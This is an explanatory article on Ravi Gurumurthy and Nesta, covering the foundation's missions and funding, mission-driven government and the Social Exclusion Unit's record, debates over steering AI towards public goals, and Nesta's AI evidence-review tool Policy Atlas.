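# Ravi Gurumurthy and Nesta on directing AI and innovation towards public goals

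## Nesta's three missions and its work as a foundation

Ravi Gurumurthy is a British policy adviser and, since December 2019, chief executive of Nesta, a research and innovation foundation in London. Much of his work is about how to direct innovation, including artificial intelligence (AI), towards social goals. His proposals involve public goals with deadlines, constant testing inside public services, and rules for the markets in data and technology. They appear in a 2024 essay, interviews and podcasts, but he has not combined them into a programme for steering AI. Some ideas that readers might attribute to him come from colleagues or from Nesta as an institution.

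### Career and public roles

Gurumurthy began his career as a researcher at the think tank Demos and also worked in London local government, according to his Nesta profile. He held posts in national government from 1999 to 2013. Nuffield College, Oxford, where he is a visiting fellow, credits him in its profile *Ravi Gurumurthy* with leading the creation of Every Child Matters (a reform that brought children's services together), the Children Act 2004 and the world's first legally binding climate legislation. In *Diversity of background always leads to better policymaking*, he told Naicker (2025) more modestly that he "helped create the Climate Change Act". The Act is a useful clue to his later views because it set a measurable target in law and left successive governments to find ways of meeting it.

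In 2013 he moved to the International Rescue Committee, a humanitarian aid organisation, where he co-founded the Airbel innovation lab. There he was responsible for designing and testing products and services for people in crisis in more than 40 countries, for problems ranging from acute malnutrition to jobs for Syrian refugees. Nesta then hired him to replace Geoff Mulgan, the recruitment firm Saxton Bampfylde announced. He also leads the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), the former Downing Street "Nudge Unit", which applies research on human behaviour to policy. Nesta bought it in 2021, and it employs about 250 people.

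Gurumurthy holds two public posts that matter here because Nesta both works with government and lobbies it. He is lead non-executive board member at the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ), and DESNZ's *Two non-executive directors appointed* gives his term as three years from 1 May 2025. His duties include deputising for the secretary of state as chair of the board and assessing the department's top civil servant each year, according to DESNZ's *Ravi Gurumurthy*. He also joined the board of NHS England in August 2025, according to the dates in its *Our leadership team*. NHS England is the national health service body that the government is merging into the health department.

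### Lottery money and a narrower strategy

Nesta began in 1998 as a public body, the National Endowment for Science, Technology and the Arts, with £250 million from the National Lottery and another £75 million from 2006. According to Nesta's own history, the secure income was meant to let it back risky British inventions over the long term, free of government funding cycles. Oakley, Hesmondhalgh and Lee (2014), in *The national trust for talent?*, trace the idea to the last years of John Major's government and count Nesta as an exception among New Labour's new institutions, many of which did not survive. In April 2012 the coalition government turned Nesta into an independent charity.

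The endowment now sits in a separate Nesta Trust, with the charity as its only trustee. The trust deed obliges the trustee to manage investment and spending with a view to keeping the assets above £260 million. Nesta's *Annual report and accounts* (2025) puts them at £418.3 million on 31 March 2025. In the year to that date, the trust took in £17.3 million of investment income and £13.6 million of gains, and it spent £35.8 million, mostly on transfers to the charity. The assets therefore shrank slightly, and Nesta concedes that the endowment did not fully keep its real value. The endowment funds only part of the group's spending, which was £73.6 million that year, including BIT. The Charity Commission's *Charity overview NESTA* also lists £15.2 million of income from 183 government contracts.

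Under Mulgan, Nesta had worked in five broad fields, from health and education to the arts. Gurumurthy and his chair wrote in Nesta's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2021) that they were impressed by the quality of this work, but that the foundation would achieve more with "a tighter focus both in our objectives and in our skills". The 2021 strategy therefore committed Nesta to three missions to 2030. A mission here is a measurable social goal with a deadline, around which many organisations plan their work.

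Four years later, Nesta (2025) narrowed its strategy further, stopping its exploratory work on secondary education, loneliness and productivity. Loneliness correlates strongly with poor physical health, but after reviewing the evidence with academics, Nesta saw no timely way to show, with enough confidence to justify the money, that one causes the other.

### The targets and the distance left

The first mission, "a fairer start", is that from 2030 every child should have "the same chance of developing to their full potential" in the early years. This goal has no number or baseline. Nesta's original, more specific goal was to eliminate by 2030 the gap in school readiness between children born into deprivation and their peers. Nesta says the new wording suits all the nations of the UK and keeps the ambition, but it also makes failure harder to detect.

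The nearest official measure is the share of young children in England who reach a "good level of development", which was 67.7% when the prime minister promised to raise it to 75% by 2028. This share can rise while the gap between rich and poor stays the same, as Nesta's staff recognise. In the 2025 accounts, they reported a minimal increase in England, a fall in Scotland and gaps in the data for Wales.

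The "A healthy life" mission aims to halve the prevalence of obesity in the UK by 2030. In its strategy, Nesta gives no starting percentage but says success would return the country to the levels of the 1990s. Its researchers used a model of human physiology and national survey data to calculate that this would require a cut of 8.5% in calories, or about 216 kilocalories a day for people with excess weight. In 2025 Nesta called obesity "stubbornly persistent". More than one in five children in their last year of primary school in England now live with obesity, and almost one in three do in the most deprived communities, according to the Obesity Health Alliance's *Health Experts Warn Government is Running Out of Time* (2026).

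Only the third mission, "a sustainable future", has a proper baseline. Nesta aims to cut household carbon emissions by 30% between 2019 and 2030. (The target set in 2021 was 28%, with zero emissions by 2048, UK Fundraising reported.) Nesta tracks its progress largely through heat pumps, because it expects the switch away from gas boilers to deliver most of the cut. Heat pumps made up around 3% of new heating installations at the time of the 2025 update, and Nesta thinks they and other low-carbon systems need to make up half by 2030. Britain had 8,800 skilled installers against a target of 40,000 by 2027, and 23% of owner-occupiers said they were likely to install a heat pump, against a target of 66%. These figures show how much remains to be done, but they don't measure emissions, so they don't show how much of the 30% cut has been achieved.

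### The supermarket example

Gurumurthy has worked in a think tank and in ministries, and he sees limits in both. In an undated interview, Cast from Clay's *Lessons from an innovation agency chief executive*, he recalls that very few think-tank ideas reached government while he worked there, because a department with a good strategy unit knows far more than outsiders do. He makes an exception for American think tanks, which have more money and exchange more staff with government. Ministries have the power, but officials who write a law or set up a fund end up far from its results. He calls Nesta a "cool intermediate thing". It invests, makes grants, runs trials and lobbies, so it can act on companies, their shareholders and ministers at the same time. This account is his own recollection, not a study, but he gives an example whose progress can be checked.

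Nesta is starting with a single retailer, which Gurumurthy doesn't name in the interview. Nesta's published strategy names its partner as Asda, which has more than 1,000 stores and 18 million customers a week. The two are running live trials of ways to shift what people buy, and they judge the results with a health score weighted by sales, so popular products count for more. The trials also have a political purpose, because if Asda can raise its score without losing money, it will be harder to argue that healthier shops are bad for business. In its 2025 accounts, Nesta described the trials as progressing well and hoped to publicise results in the coming year.

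Nesta also works through investors to get every chain measured in the same way. In March 2024 it began a partnership with ShareAction, a charity that organises institutional shareholders, and it has committed £1.1 million over three years. ShareAction encourages investors to treat bad nutrition as a financial risk and to press food companies for figures on how healthy their sales are. Nesta reports that Nestlé is changing how it measures its products and has attributed the change to ShareAction. But voluntary pressure has limits. The Food Foundation's *Mandatory Reporting and Target Setting* (2026), a briefing for investors, cites a 2015 study of 161 voluntary schemes, many of which suffered because too few companies took part and those that made an effort competed on unequal terms.

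The last step is therefore a legal requirement. Nesta proposed that large supermarkets should have to reach a minimum health score. Footprint's *Mandatory health reporting finally arrives* describes this as an application of the government's own nutrient profiling model, a formula for rating foods. Nesta estimates that this policy alone could reduce national obesity by 20% at no cost to business. Gurumurthy favours it partly for political reasons. He advises choosing something "a little bit more technocratic" that opponents will struggle to weaponise. He prefers a third-best policy that can pass, and is impatient with people who propose a worldwide carbon price and then call politicians useless for not delivering it.

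Ministers have adopted the idea but have not yet implemented it. In June 2025 Wes Streeting, then health secretary, promised targets for the average shopping basket and presented them as an alternative to "traditional nanny statism", as quoted in Grocery Gazette's *Supermarkets back ‘world-first’ government healthy food rules, amid risk of fines* (2025). The 10-Year Health Plan, published in July, was more cautious, committing the government to mandatory reporting of healthy food sales by the end of this Parliament, in 2029. Mandatory targets would come in the next term of government, according to the Food Foundation's *Healthy food sales reporting*.

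The government planned to consult on the details in spring 2026. That March, in *Healthier Food Targets and Reporting (HFTR)*, Chaudhary, Cooper and Holmes (2026) told the board of the Food Standards Agency, which may regulate the scheme, that the health department would consult "in due course". On 12 November, 68 organisations and experts complained in an open letter that there was still no consultation. The Obesity Health Alliance coordinated the letter, and Nesta has a seat on its steering committee, so the complaint comes from an ally of Nesta. In *Danone, Intersnack to report on “healthy food” sales in UK*, Bhowmik (2026) names Danone and Carlsberg among a group of companies that will report before the law requires them to.

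No mandatory target is in force yet, so there is no evidence of what one does to people's weight. The 20% figure comes from modelling by the organisation that designed the policy, and even if it is right, it is only two-fifths of the halving that Nesta wants. Timing is a bigger problem. Nesta itself thinks the food environment has to change by 2029 for obesity to halve by 2030, but only reporting is due in 2029, so it is hard to see how this route can deliver the mission on time. The Food Foundation also warns that companies may game the metric, and Sarah Woolnough of the King's Fund, a health think tank, has said the rules may miss takeaways and convenience stores, as reported in Ingredients Network's *Can the UK’s new healthy food rules work?*.

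The episode supports part of what Gurumurthy says about reach, since a foundation with a few hundred staff got its proposal into a national health plan. But the order of events doesn't quite match his account, in which policy follows from practice. Ministers made their announcement before Nesta had publicised results from Asda. Access seems to have mattered more than the trials. Nesta presented its obesity plan to Streeting and the chief medical officer, and Gurumurthy co-chaired the health plan's working group on prevention.

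### Who gets to choose the goals

Nesta's missions were not put to a public vote, although the endowment behind them was public money. Nesta defends this mostly on legal grounds. Its trustees state that they follow the Charity Commission's guidance on public benefit and consider how each proposal would advance the charity's objects. Those objects, which include advancing health, environmental protection and citizenship through innovation, are wide enough to cover loneliness as well as obesity, so they permit Nesta's missions but give no reason to choose them over others. Nesta justifies that choice on grounds of effectiveness. Gurumurthy wrote in 2025 that none of the three problems was intractable and that none looked likely to go away without further intervention.

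Nesta is subject to little outside oversight. The science secretary appoints a Protector to oversee the trust's administration, a narrower remit than overseeing its choice of goals. The last Protector's term ended in March 2022, and when Nesta published its 2025 accounts he was still filling in as "governance advisor" because ministers had not completed the search for a successor. The trustees are the company's only members, and a board committee manages the recruitment of new trustees.

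Some of this is deliberate, since the founders wanted an institution protected from political pressure. Nesta also has no power to compel anybody. It can propose a supermarket target, but only ministers and Parliament, who answer to voters, can impose one. That is a decent defence as long as different people propose and decide, but it is weaker when the foundation's chief executive co-chairs a group that advises on the plan, or sits on the board of the department responsible for home heating. Gurumurthy declares his paid post at Nesta and BIT in the DESNZ register of interests, which lets others allow for it but doesn't settle who should choose the goals.

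### Nesta's earlier statements on AI

People at Nesta had asked the same question about AI before the foundation had any missions. Some months into the Covid-19 pandemic, Aleks Berditchevskaia, Peter Baeck, Juan Mateos-Garcia, Harry Armstrong, Wayne Holmes and Katja Bego published a statement for Nesta objecting that commercial and military applications dominated AI, while work on social problems got relatively little support. They wanted "public interest AI", which would be aimed at the problems where it could do the most social good and would spread the benefits more widely.

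They asked for better evidence on who is developing AI and what effect it has, and for funders to put money where the social return is highest. They also wanted more AI that helps groups think together, since most applications replace individuals or speed them up, and they wanted a much wider range of people to help shape the technology. Some of their evidence came from Nesta's own analysis of research papers, which suggested that scientists were underusing AI against Covid-19 and that those who did use it drew less on other disciplines. An unsigned, undated project page at Nesta lists the same four aims under the heading of AI "applied in the long-term public interest".

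The statement appeared after Gurumurthy took over, but research teams he inherited wrote it, and his name is not on it. Nesta did not make AI a mission in 2021. In his foreword to the 2025 update, Gurumurthy treats AI as a means, promising to look at how it "can further each of our missions", and Nesta's ventures now include Ogma, an AI assistant for speech and language therapy. The statement's six authors wanted more people to have a say in what AI is for. Nesta's Centre for Collective Intelligence still works on this in a smaller way, and has piloted tools in Türkiye that let communities check AI systems for themselves.

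## The case for setting public goals for innovation

Gurumurthy's own argument for public goals is about how to run a government, and AI is only a small part of it. He made it in an April 2024 New Statesman essay, also published on Nesta's website as *Mission-driven government* (2024). Labour was in opposition at the time, and Keir Starmer was promising five missions, on growth, clean energy, the NHS, crime and education. Mission-driven government means organising government around a few such goals, with teams that work across departments and learn by experiment. Gurumurthy thought the idea still lacked a method, and he drew much of the one he proposed from his first job in Whitehall.

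### The argument of the 2024 essay

That job was in the Social Exclusion Unit, a team Tony Blair created to work on problems that fell between departments. The unit aimed to cut rough sleeping by two-thirds, halve teenage pregnancies and cut school exclusions by a third. Gurumurthy's method starts with ambitious targets like these. He argues that they force people to deal with the causes of a problem, because easing the symptoms won't be enough to meet them.

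The next step is to put one person in charge and give them enough power and money to do "whatever it took", along with a team drawn from several departments. Up to half the staff came from outside Whitehall. Louise Casey, who led the work on rough sleeping, came from the charity sector.

Gurumurthy says most government strategies list initiatives under a lofty objective, but nobody works out whether they add up to it. The unit took its targets literally, so it tried to estimate what its policies would achieve and whether the trend was on course. If the policies would achieve only half the target, the team knows early that it needs something else. Gurumurthy credits Michael Barber, who ran Blair's delivery unit, with spreading this practice across government.

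The last step is to keep revising the policies by experiment, and here Gurumurthy breaks with New Labour. Under Blair, as he describes it, civil servants designed a policy, created incentives through inspection or competition, and left others to implement it. Ministers could claim success once they had announced the plan. Gurumurthy thinks nobody knows enough at the start to write such a plan. He wants schools, hospitals and other services to experiment constantly as part of their ordinary work, and policymakers to work backwards from what succeeds.

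He also rejects New Labour's attitude to staff. Governments used data mainly to hold professionals to account, and Blair complained of the "scars on my back" from trying to change the public sector. Gurumurthy thinks innovation depends most on the knowledge and energy of frontline staff. He therefore argues that mission-driven government has to be "deliberative as well as technocratic" and involve citizens too. He mentions AI here only as a way to find schools, police forces and hospitals that do unusually well.

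A leader who has a fixed target and is free to do whatever it takes to meet it has little reason to listen to people who think the target is wrong. Gurumurthy invites staff and citizens to help find ways to meet the goal, but he offers no procedure for them to change it.

### The Social Exclusion Unit's record

Gurumurthy's main evidence for the method is that "all three targets were met". Official figures fully support him on only one of them.

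The government met its target for reducing rough sleeping before the 2002 deadline. Officials counted 1,851 people sleeping rough in England in June 1998 and 532 in November 2001, a fall of 71.3%, according to Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament. Charities disputed the 2001 count. Public Finance's *Charities question homeless figures* (2001) reports the Simon Community's claim that police had harassed some people into leaving the streets on the night of the count. But the numbers had fallen at every count since 1998, and Christie and Crowson, writing for History & Policy, find that Labour sustained the reduction until 2010.

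The unit's original goal for schools was wider than the one Gurumurthy recalls. In its 1998 report, the unit promised to cut truancy, fixed-term exclusions and permanent exclusions by a third by 2002. The deputy prime minister announced success on permanent exclusions a year early, according to Hansard (2001). Schools then pressed for more freedom to exclude pupils, ministers changed the policy and exclusions rose again, as Slater reported in the education newspaper Tes. The government missed the truancy target, and an earlier Tes article described unauthorised absence as stuck at 0.7%.

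The teenage pregnancy target was to halve the rate of conceptions among under-18s in England by 2010. *Joined-up policy making* (Wallace and Hadley, 2026) reports that the rate had fallen by just over a quarter when Labour left office that year. It had halved by 2014, four years late, from 46.6 to 22.8 per thousand girls aged 15 to 17. By then a coalition was in government and had closed the national Teenage Pregnancy Unit. Full Fact's *Underage teenage pregnancy rates* also shows the shortfall in 2010, using figures for England and Wales together, with conceptions down from 44,119 in 1998 to 34,633.

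Wallace ran the Social Exclusion Unit and Hadley ran the Teenage Pregnancy Unit, so they have reason to think well of the strategy, but they say it is impossible to establish what caused the fall. Teenagers were starting to have sex later and using more reliable contraception, but they were also drinking less and missing less school, and child poverty had fallen.

Their account gives some support to Gurumurthy's last step. A 2005 review found that the rate had fallen by only 11% and that some areas had made no progress. Officials looked at the areas improving fastest and found that they shared several features, including contraception services that young people trusted and good sex education. Ministers and officials then met leaders in 21 areas to persuade them that they could do the same. The national decline sped up after 2007. The timing doesn't prove that the review was responsible, but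 the original plan was clearly not enough, and the government changed it early enough to learn something.

### Three roles for the state

After Labour won the 2024 election, Nesta and the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, published a guide for the new administration. Gurumurthy, Owen and colleagues, in *What does a ‘mission-driven’ approach to government mean*, separate "moonshot" goals, which are "almost impossible", from "committed" targets, which are hard but achievable. On that scheme, the teenage pregnancy target looks like a moonshot that was worth setting even though the government missed the deadline. This is a fair defence, but it has a cost. If missing a goal doesn't count against the method, its supporters need some other way to tell whether it works. (Their example of a moonshot is halving obesity, one of Nesta's own missions.)

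Gurumurthy and colleagues want government to be "firm on 'what'" and "flexible on 'how'". A mission team writes down the assumptions behind its plan and mainly tests those that matter most and have the weakest evidence. It also funds more projects than it should need, because some will fail. They admit that this is hard to accept when money is tight.

They give the state three roles. The first is to drive innovation in public services, mostly by helping average and poor performers adapt what the best already do. Services would also set aside less than 1% of their resources for research and development.

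The second role is to shape markets by using standards, regulation, purchasing or targets to change what is profitable for firms. This suits problems such as climate change and diet, where private companies make most of the decisions. For example, the government guarantees wind farms a price for their electricity, which makes it cheaper for them to borrow. Gurumurthy and colleagues add that the state can take equity stakes, so that the public shares in profits that the state's decisions helped to create.

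The third is to harness collective intelligence, meaning the combined knowledge of staff and citizens. Their most concrete proposal here is to have AI interview thousands of public servants, summarise the answers and send the findings back to them. Leaders could then change course and explain how they had responded to common concerns. Consultation on that scale used to take so long that governments avoided it.

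The section on net zero is hard to reconcile with being flexible about means. In it, Gurumurthy and colleagues want government to become more directive about its vision, "including the specific type and location of technologies", which means the state chooses the "how" as well as the "what". Their reason is that nobody will build a port for offshore wind farms that may never exist, so somebody has to decide what the country is building.

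Gurumurthy and colleagues name the economist Mariana Mazzucato as the main intellectual source of mission-driven government, although Gurumurthy's essay doesn't mention her. She and Rainer Kattel summarise their case in Civil Service World's *Bold goals and grand challenges*. They think government should steer the whole economy towards chosen goals and help to create new markets, rather than step in only when markets fail, which is how economists often justify state action. They argue that when government sets a clear direction, firms expect growth in that area and invest in it. They also want governments to rebuild their own skills and stop handing core work to consultants.

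Both versions rely on experiment and on feeding the results back into policy. Mazzucato starts by asking what kind of economy the state should help to create, while Gurumurthy's essay starts with how a team can change a measured outcome. His version is easier to check, but hers deals more fully with which technologies an economy develops, which is the question that AI raises.

### IPPR's case for directing AI

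The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a progressive think tank, has tried to set out what ministers should want AI companies to build, which neither the essay nor the guide does. The argument is IPPR's, not Gurumurthy's. In *Acceleration is not a strategy*, Powell and Jung (2026) describe European governments as caught between speeding AI up, through investment, computing power and faster adoption, and trying to prevent defined harms. They think a third policy, which they call "AI directionism", is largely missing. It would mean deciding what AI is for and steering it towards that purpose.

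Powell and Jung cite earlier IPPR research, which found that 85% of AI applications aim at general improvements to processes and only 15% at specific problems in specific sectors. In health, far more AI firms work on clinical uses than on prevention. They acknowledge that Britain has an AI incubator inside government and a set of "exemplar" projects, but they consider these modest compared with the effort going into growth.

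They would put engineers in schools and hospitals to find out where AI helps. Public bodies, which now tend to buy software licences, would instead pay for outcomes such as fewer hospital admissions. Governments would also create markets by law, modelled on the British rule that a rising share of the new cars a manufacturer sells must be zero-emission. One AI version would require a rising share of data centres to use AI to shift their electricity demand away from peak hours.

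The health example is persuasive. Much of the benefit of prevention goes to patients and the health service years later, so a company that sells it may struggle to find anyone to pay for it. The 85% figure is weaker evidence, because it counts applications without measuring their value. A general tool that drafts letters might free more of a nurse's time than a specialised one. Powell and Jung themselves expect markets to fill some of the gaps eventually.

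### The market-led case and Gurumurthy's replies

The alternative is market-led development, in which private investment and consumer demand mainly determine a technology's direction. Britain moved towards this approach in the 1980s, as Laurie Smith recounts in Nesta's *Catalysing innovation for missions outside government*. The state focused on basic research and left applied innovation largely to business, which it supported with measures such as tax credits that favoured no particular sector.

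The classic argument for this comes from Friedrich Hayek, who pointed out in 1945 that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it is local knowledge no official could collect. Prices let people act on it anyway. A minister drawing up a list of priority uses for AI won't know which form wastes the most time in a clinic, but the clinic's manager does and will pay for a tool that deals with it.

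Gurumurthy accepts much of this. It is close to his own complaint about plans written in Whitehall, and it is why he wants to build policy from frontline results. Progressive Britain's *From Instruction to Innovation* (2025) quotes Geoff Mulgan, his predecessor at Nesta, making a similar point, that capable staff won't serve as mere agents for "leaders who know less than them". Building policy from frontline results answers the objection best in public services, which mostly have no prices to carry the information. It does less to justify steering products that people and firms already choose and pay for.

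Governments also have a poor record of picking technologies. Britain and France built Concorde, and only their own national airlines bought it. Britain chose the advanced gas-cooled reactor in 1965, and Dungeness B, the first such station it ordered, produced no electricity until 1983. Private investors also back many failures, but they stop when they run out of money or patience, while a minister who cancels a project has to admit a mistake in public. Subsidies also attract lobbyists. Gurumurthy and colleagues mention a smaller error, in which bad estimates of offshore wind speeds led to mispriced subsidies and cost millions.

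Their answer is to back several options and drop the weakest. Smith suggests using challenge prizes to avoid picking at all, since the sponsor defines success and leaves the method open. The £8 million Longitude Prize, launched in 2014, was for a quick, cheap test of whether a patient needs antibiotics. The winner, announced ten years later, gives a result in half an hour. The Manchester Prize offers £1 million a year for AI that serves the public good. Such prizes can draw attention to a neglected problem, but they are far too small to change the direction of an industry. Backing several options helps only if ministers drop the bad ones, and the critics doubt they will.

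The hardest objection to setting public goals is that nobody foresees the most important uses of general-purpose technologies such as electricity or computing. Nvidia, which Powell and Jung say holds roughly 80% of the market for AI accelerator chips, built its business on graphics for video games. A government pursuing machine intelligence in the 1990s would probably not have started by funding better game graphics. On this view, we should expect a large share of general applications from a technology like AI, and that share doesn't show that the market has gone wrong. Steering talent towards the problems that officials recognise today could delay uses that nobody has thought of yet, without anyone noticing the loss.

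Gurumurthy doesn't address this objection in the essay or the guide, but his method allows a partial reply. A mission sets a social outcome as the goal, so it doesn't require a forecast of the technology. A team charged with reducing hospital admissions can use whatever the market invents. Smith wants to redirect only "a modest fraction" of Britain's £12.8 billion of public research spending. A policy on that scale leaves most of AI's development to the market and changes what the state buys and funds. The objection has more force against IPPR's larger programme, which would use quotas as well as tax changes that favour tools that assist workers over tools that replace them. Even there, it is a stronger argument against choosing particular uses than against paying for neglected outcomes such as prevention.

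### What became of Labour's missions

Some critics doubt that missions are a way to run a country. In *Why mission-led government is not the solution to UK’s governability crisis*, a University of Bath blog post, Newman, Ayres and Bates (2026) point out that the idea developed around science and technology, with the Moon landing as its standard example. Governing a country means coordinating departments, councils and companies over many years, with competing goals. A mission gives them a shared goal but not a method for coordinating. Newman and colleagues therefore argue that the government has mistaken missions, a framework for finding solutions, for the solution itself.

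Gurumurthy and colleagues had proposed that each mission have a lead minister, a joint bid for money from the departments involved and a permanent strategy team, with 30 to 60 officials in their example on crime. But they advised against restructuring across government, which they thought would waste time and energy. Newman and colleagues think the problem requires bold structural reform, including more local control of money and weaker incentives for politicians to think short-term.

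Starmer's time in office supports the critics' case. In December 2024 he restated the five missions, added milestones and promised that mission-driven government would "change the nature of governing itself", according to the Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor*. A year later Eaton (2025), in *Starmer still lacks a true mission*, wrote that the missions had quickly been marginalised. The Institute for Government, which had helped to write the guide, later concluded that the idea had "evaporated into nothingness" as Starmer entered Downing Street. Hill (2025), in *All I want for Christmas is economic growth*, drew the pro-market conclusion that Starmer should now remove every policy standing in the way of growth.

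Supporters of missions can answer that nobody really tried them. James Plunkett, then at Nesta, had warned in Nesta's *Mission Public* of "mission-washing", in which government creates new units and job titles and nothing else changes. That may well be what happened, but if supporters say every failed mission was not a real one, no evidence can count against the idea. Gurumurthy and colleagues also describe missions as challenges of ten years or more that need sustained leadership from the top, which British politics has lately been bad at supplying. Lawless (2026) notes in *UK leader Burnham gathers his Cabinet after sweeping away Starmer supporters* that Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer in July 2026, is the seventh prime minister since 2016. The Climate Change Act may be a better model here because its target is set in law.

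Burnham has kept the word "mission" but changed the emphasis. Shortly before taking office he promised a "10-year mission to raise living standards", led by a new centre called No.10 North, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham*. His "operating principle" would be cooperation within places, according to Global Government Forum's *Britain’s likely next prime minister sets out plan for ‘more streamlined state’* (2026). He has also pledged to end street sleeping, a goal similar to that of Casey's team. The Institute for Government's *Andy Burnham's 10-year plan* warns that his programme needs "delivery architecture" to drive change in government. The institute and Nesta told Starmer much the same in 2024.

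## Using AI to find and test what works in public services

In his essay, Gurumurthy mentions only in passing that AI could find unusually successful public services. He told Cast from Clay how this might work, using teachers as his example. This is his most concrete account of what AI could do for public services, but he presents it as something "you could imagine", not as a project Nesta is running.

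### Learning from the best teachers

Gurumurthy says it is already possible to identify the best teachers of deprived pupils, but not to see what they do differently in the classroom. He notes that schools recorded lessons during the Covid-19 pandemic. Software that analyses language could log what each teacher does in the recordings, such as how often they ask pupils to explain an answer. An analyst would then look for practices that are associated with better results.

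Gurumurthy would test these practices "more rigorously before scaling" and then spread the ones that work. This is a search for positive deviance, in which some people or services get unusually good results in conditions where others do worse. It appeals to reformers because someone has already made the solution work under ordinary conditions, so others can probably afford it too.

Officials would turn to policy last, after a practice has been shown to work, and ask what change in funding or regulation would let everyone use it. Gurumurthy calls this being able to "reverse engineer policy from practice". He wants services to experiment constantly through A/B testing, giving two versions of something to randomly chosen groups and comparing the results.

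AI greatly reduces the work needed for one of these steps, watching lessons, but it does little to speed up the testing. Because it can look for hundreds of patterns at once, it will also find more that aren't real.

### Why the patterns need testing

Luck can make schools look much better than they are. Suppose that officials rank 1,000 schools by how well their poorest pupils do, and that half the variance in scores comes from true quality and half from chance, such as an unusually able year group or a favourable exam paper. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, the top 100 schools will average about 17.5 points above the mean. The best estimate of their real lead is half of that, or about 9 points, because quality accounts for half the variance. The rest is luck, and on average the schools would lose it the next year even if nobody changed anything.

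Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that the software measures 200 teaching practices that make no difference to results. Analysts commonly accept a finding if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time, so about ten of the 200 will look effective. Suppose the software also measures ten practices that do work, and the analysis detects eight of them. Officials would then have 18 promising practices, more than half of them useless, and they couldn't tell which ones work.

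Checking the 18 against a fresh set of lessons would remove most of the flukes, but not the practices that are associated with good results without causing them. Teachers may ask longer questions because their classes are calm, and the calm may be what raises marks. To find out, researchers have to ask randomly chosen teachers to adopt the practice and compare their pupils' results with those of other teachers' pupils. That can take a school year, however fast the software is.

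Constant testing of this kind is possible. J-PAL's *Twelve iterative A/B tests to optimize tutoring for scale* describes a tutoring programme that tested one small change after another. Inviting parents to help lead the tutoring phone calls doubled the programme's effectiveness and cost nothing extra. Tutors and managers also came to rely more on evidence. But repeated testing needs the same caution as screening. A programme that tests twelve useless changes at the 5% significance level has a 46% chance of at least one false success, so it should retest a change that gives a surprising result before adopting it more widely.

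This approach remains the exception in policymaking, according to the Behavioural Insights Team's *Test and learn* (2025), which credits it with saving Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, after a troubled start. Mallory Durran, who runs Nesta's applied research, said on Nesta's podcast *The Policy Fix* that one reason is that a minister who pays to evaluate a policy may learn that it failed, which is frightening within a single parliamentary term. Genna Barnett and Laurie Smith, writing for Nesta, suggest that civil servants should be able to win promotion for a well-planned experiment with a negative result.

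### Policy Atlas

Nesta's AI tool for policymakers, Policy Atlas, uses evidence that researchers and governments have already published, whereas the classroom method is meant to find good practice that nobody has written up. Nesta's data scientists built the tool, and Gurumurthy's most visible role has been chairing a public discussion of it in September 2026. Nesta said when announcing the event that a rigorous evidence review can take up to 1,000 hours. Its comparison of more than 30 obesity policies took two years, and few civil servants can wait that long.

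Nesta's *Using AI to generate policy blueprints* describes an early version of Policy Atlas, using the example of paying for heat pumps. The user enters a question, and a language model suggests narrower ones. The user can then restrict the search by date, country, research method or type of outcome. Policy Atlas searches OpenAlex, an index of academic work, and Overton, an index of policy documents. The two indexes now hold more than 420 million items in total, according to Nesta's *Putting evidence at the centre of policymaking*.

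Language models then screen the titles and abstracts for relevance and sort each document by type of evidence. The software extracts the problems, the policies tried or proposed, and the outcomes from the remaining documents, using the full text where available. It groups similar policies and produces a review with citations. In the early version, users could also ask a chatbot further questions, which it answered by drawing on the collected documents. Nesta plans to add value-for-money analysis and a comparison of each option with doing nothing.

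The hardest part has been showing users how far to trust each finding. Nesta first had a language model award each document up to five stars, but the ratings were inconsistent and users couldn't tell where they came from. As Nesta's *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* explains, the model now only assigns each document to a category. Fixed rules turn the category into a score, with systematic reviews at the top and expert opinion at the bottom, and deduct marks for small samples in causal studies. Users can see the model's reason for each choice and disagree with it. The drawback is that the score mostly reflects the type of study rather than how well the researchers did it. Randomised trials get the same score as quasi-experiments, which compare groups that weren't randomly assigned.

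Nesta tested the sorting on 90 documents that people had already labelled. The best combination of model and instructions matched those labels 76.7% of the time, putting 21 documents in the wrong category. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be between 67% and 84%. Nesta also chose this combination by its score on the same documents, so the score is probably a little too high, for the same reason that luck inflates the top schools' results in the invented example.

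That test covers only one step. A policymaker also needs to know whether Policy Atlas finds the right studies and reports them correctly. Nesta said it would use the tool to repeat some of its own systematic reviews, including one on parenting programmes, and publish the comparison. In its September 2026 account of the tool, Nesta gave no result and said evaluation was continuing.

According to that account, about 100 people in government have tried Policy Atlas, and it has handled more than 1,000 searches. These figures are evidence of demand, but not of accuracy or better policy. The pilots include work in the energy department, where Gurumurthy sits on the board, and that is a good reason for someone outside Nesta to judge them.

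Policy Atlas is also the best-documented use of AI across Nesta's three missions, though the results so far are limited. The parenting review belongs to the early-years mission, the obesity comparison was the model for the tool's output, and the worked example was about heat pumps. The 90 test documents came from all three missions, but Nesta gives only a combined accuracy figure. It does not report any effect on school readiness, obesity or household emissions.

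Two other studies suggest what a proper comparison might find. In *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*, Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues (2025) had two junior researchers at the Behavioural Insights Team review the same question about technology and growth, one with AI tools and one without. The AI-assisted review took about 90 hours, 23% less than the 118 hours for the other. Most of the time saved was in analysing and summarising the studies, but the AI-assisted first draft needed more revision, which offset some of the gain. The finished reviews were of similar quality, but each cited roughly 20 studies and they had only four in common.

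The estimate of time saved is out of date, because the researchers did the work in early 2024 with ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2. The lack of overlap may be a more lasting finding. Two people working without AI might also have chosen different studies, and Egan and colleagues had no second human-only review to show how much of the difference came from the software. Still, the lack of overlap means that Nesta can't judge Policy Atlas just by counting how many of a human reviewer's sources it finds. Avis et al. (2026) tried three kinds of AI tool on 19 rapid evidence products and found them promising for early-stage research but limited on complex questions with many parts, which are common in policy.

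### Asking the public

An accurate AI tool can still fail if people won't accept it, so Nesta's Centre for Collective Intelligence, led by Kathy Peach, tests public consent to particular tools. This fits Gurumurthy's view that government should be deliberative as well as technocratic, but the method is the centre's work, not his.

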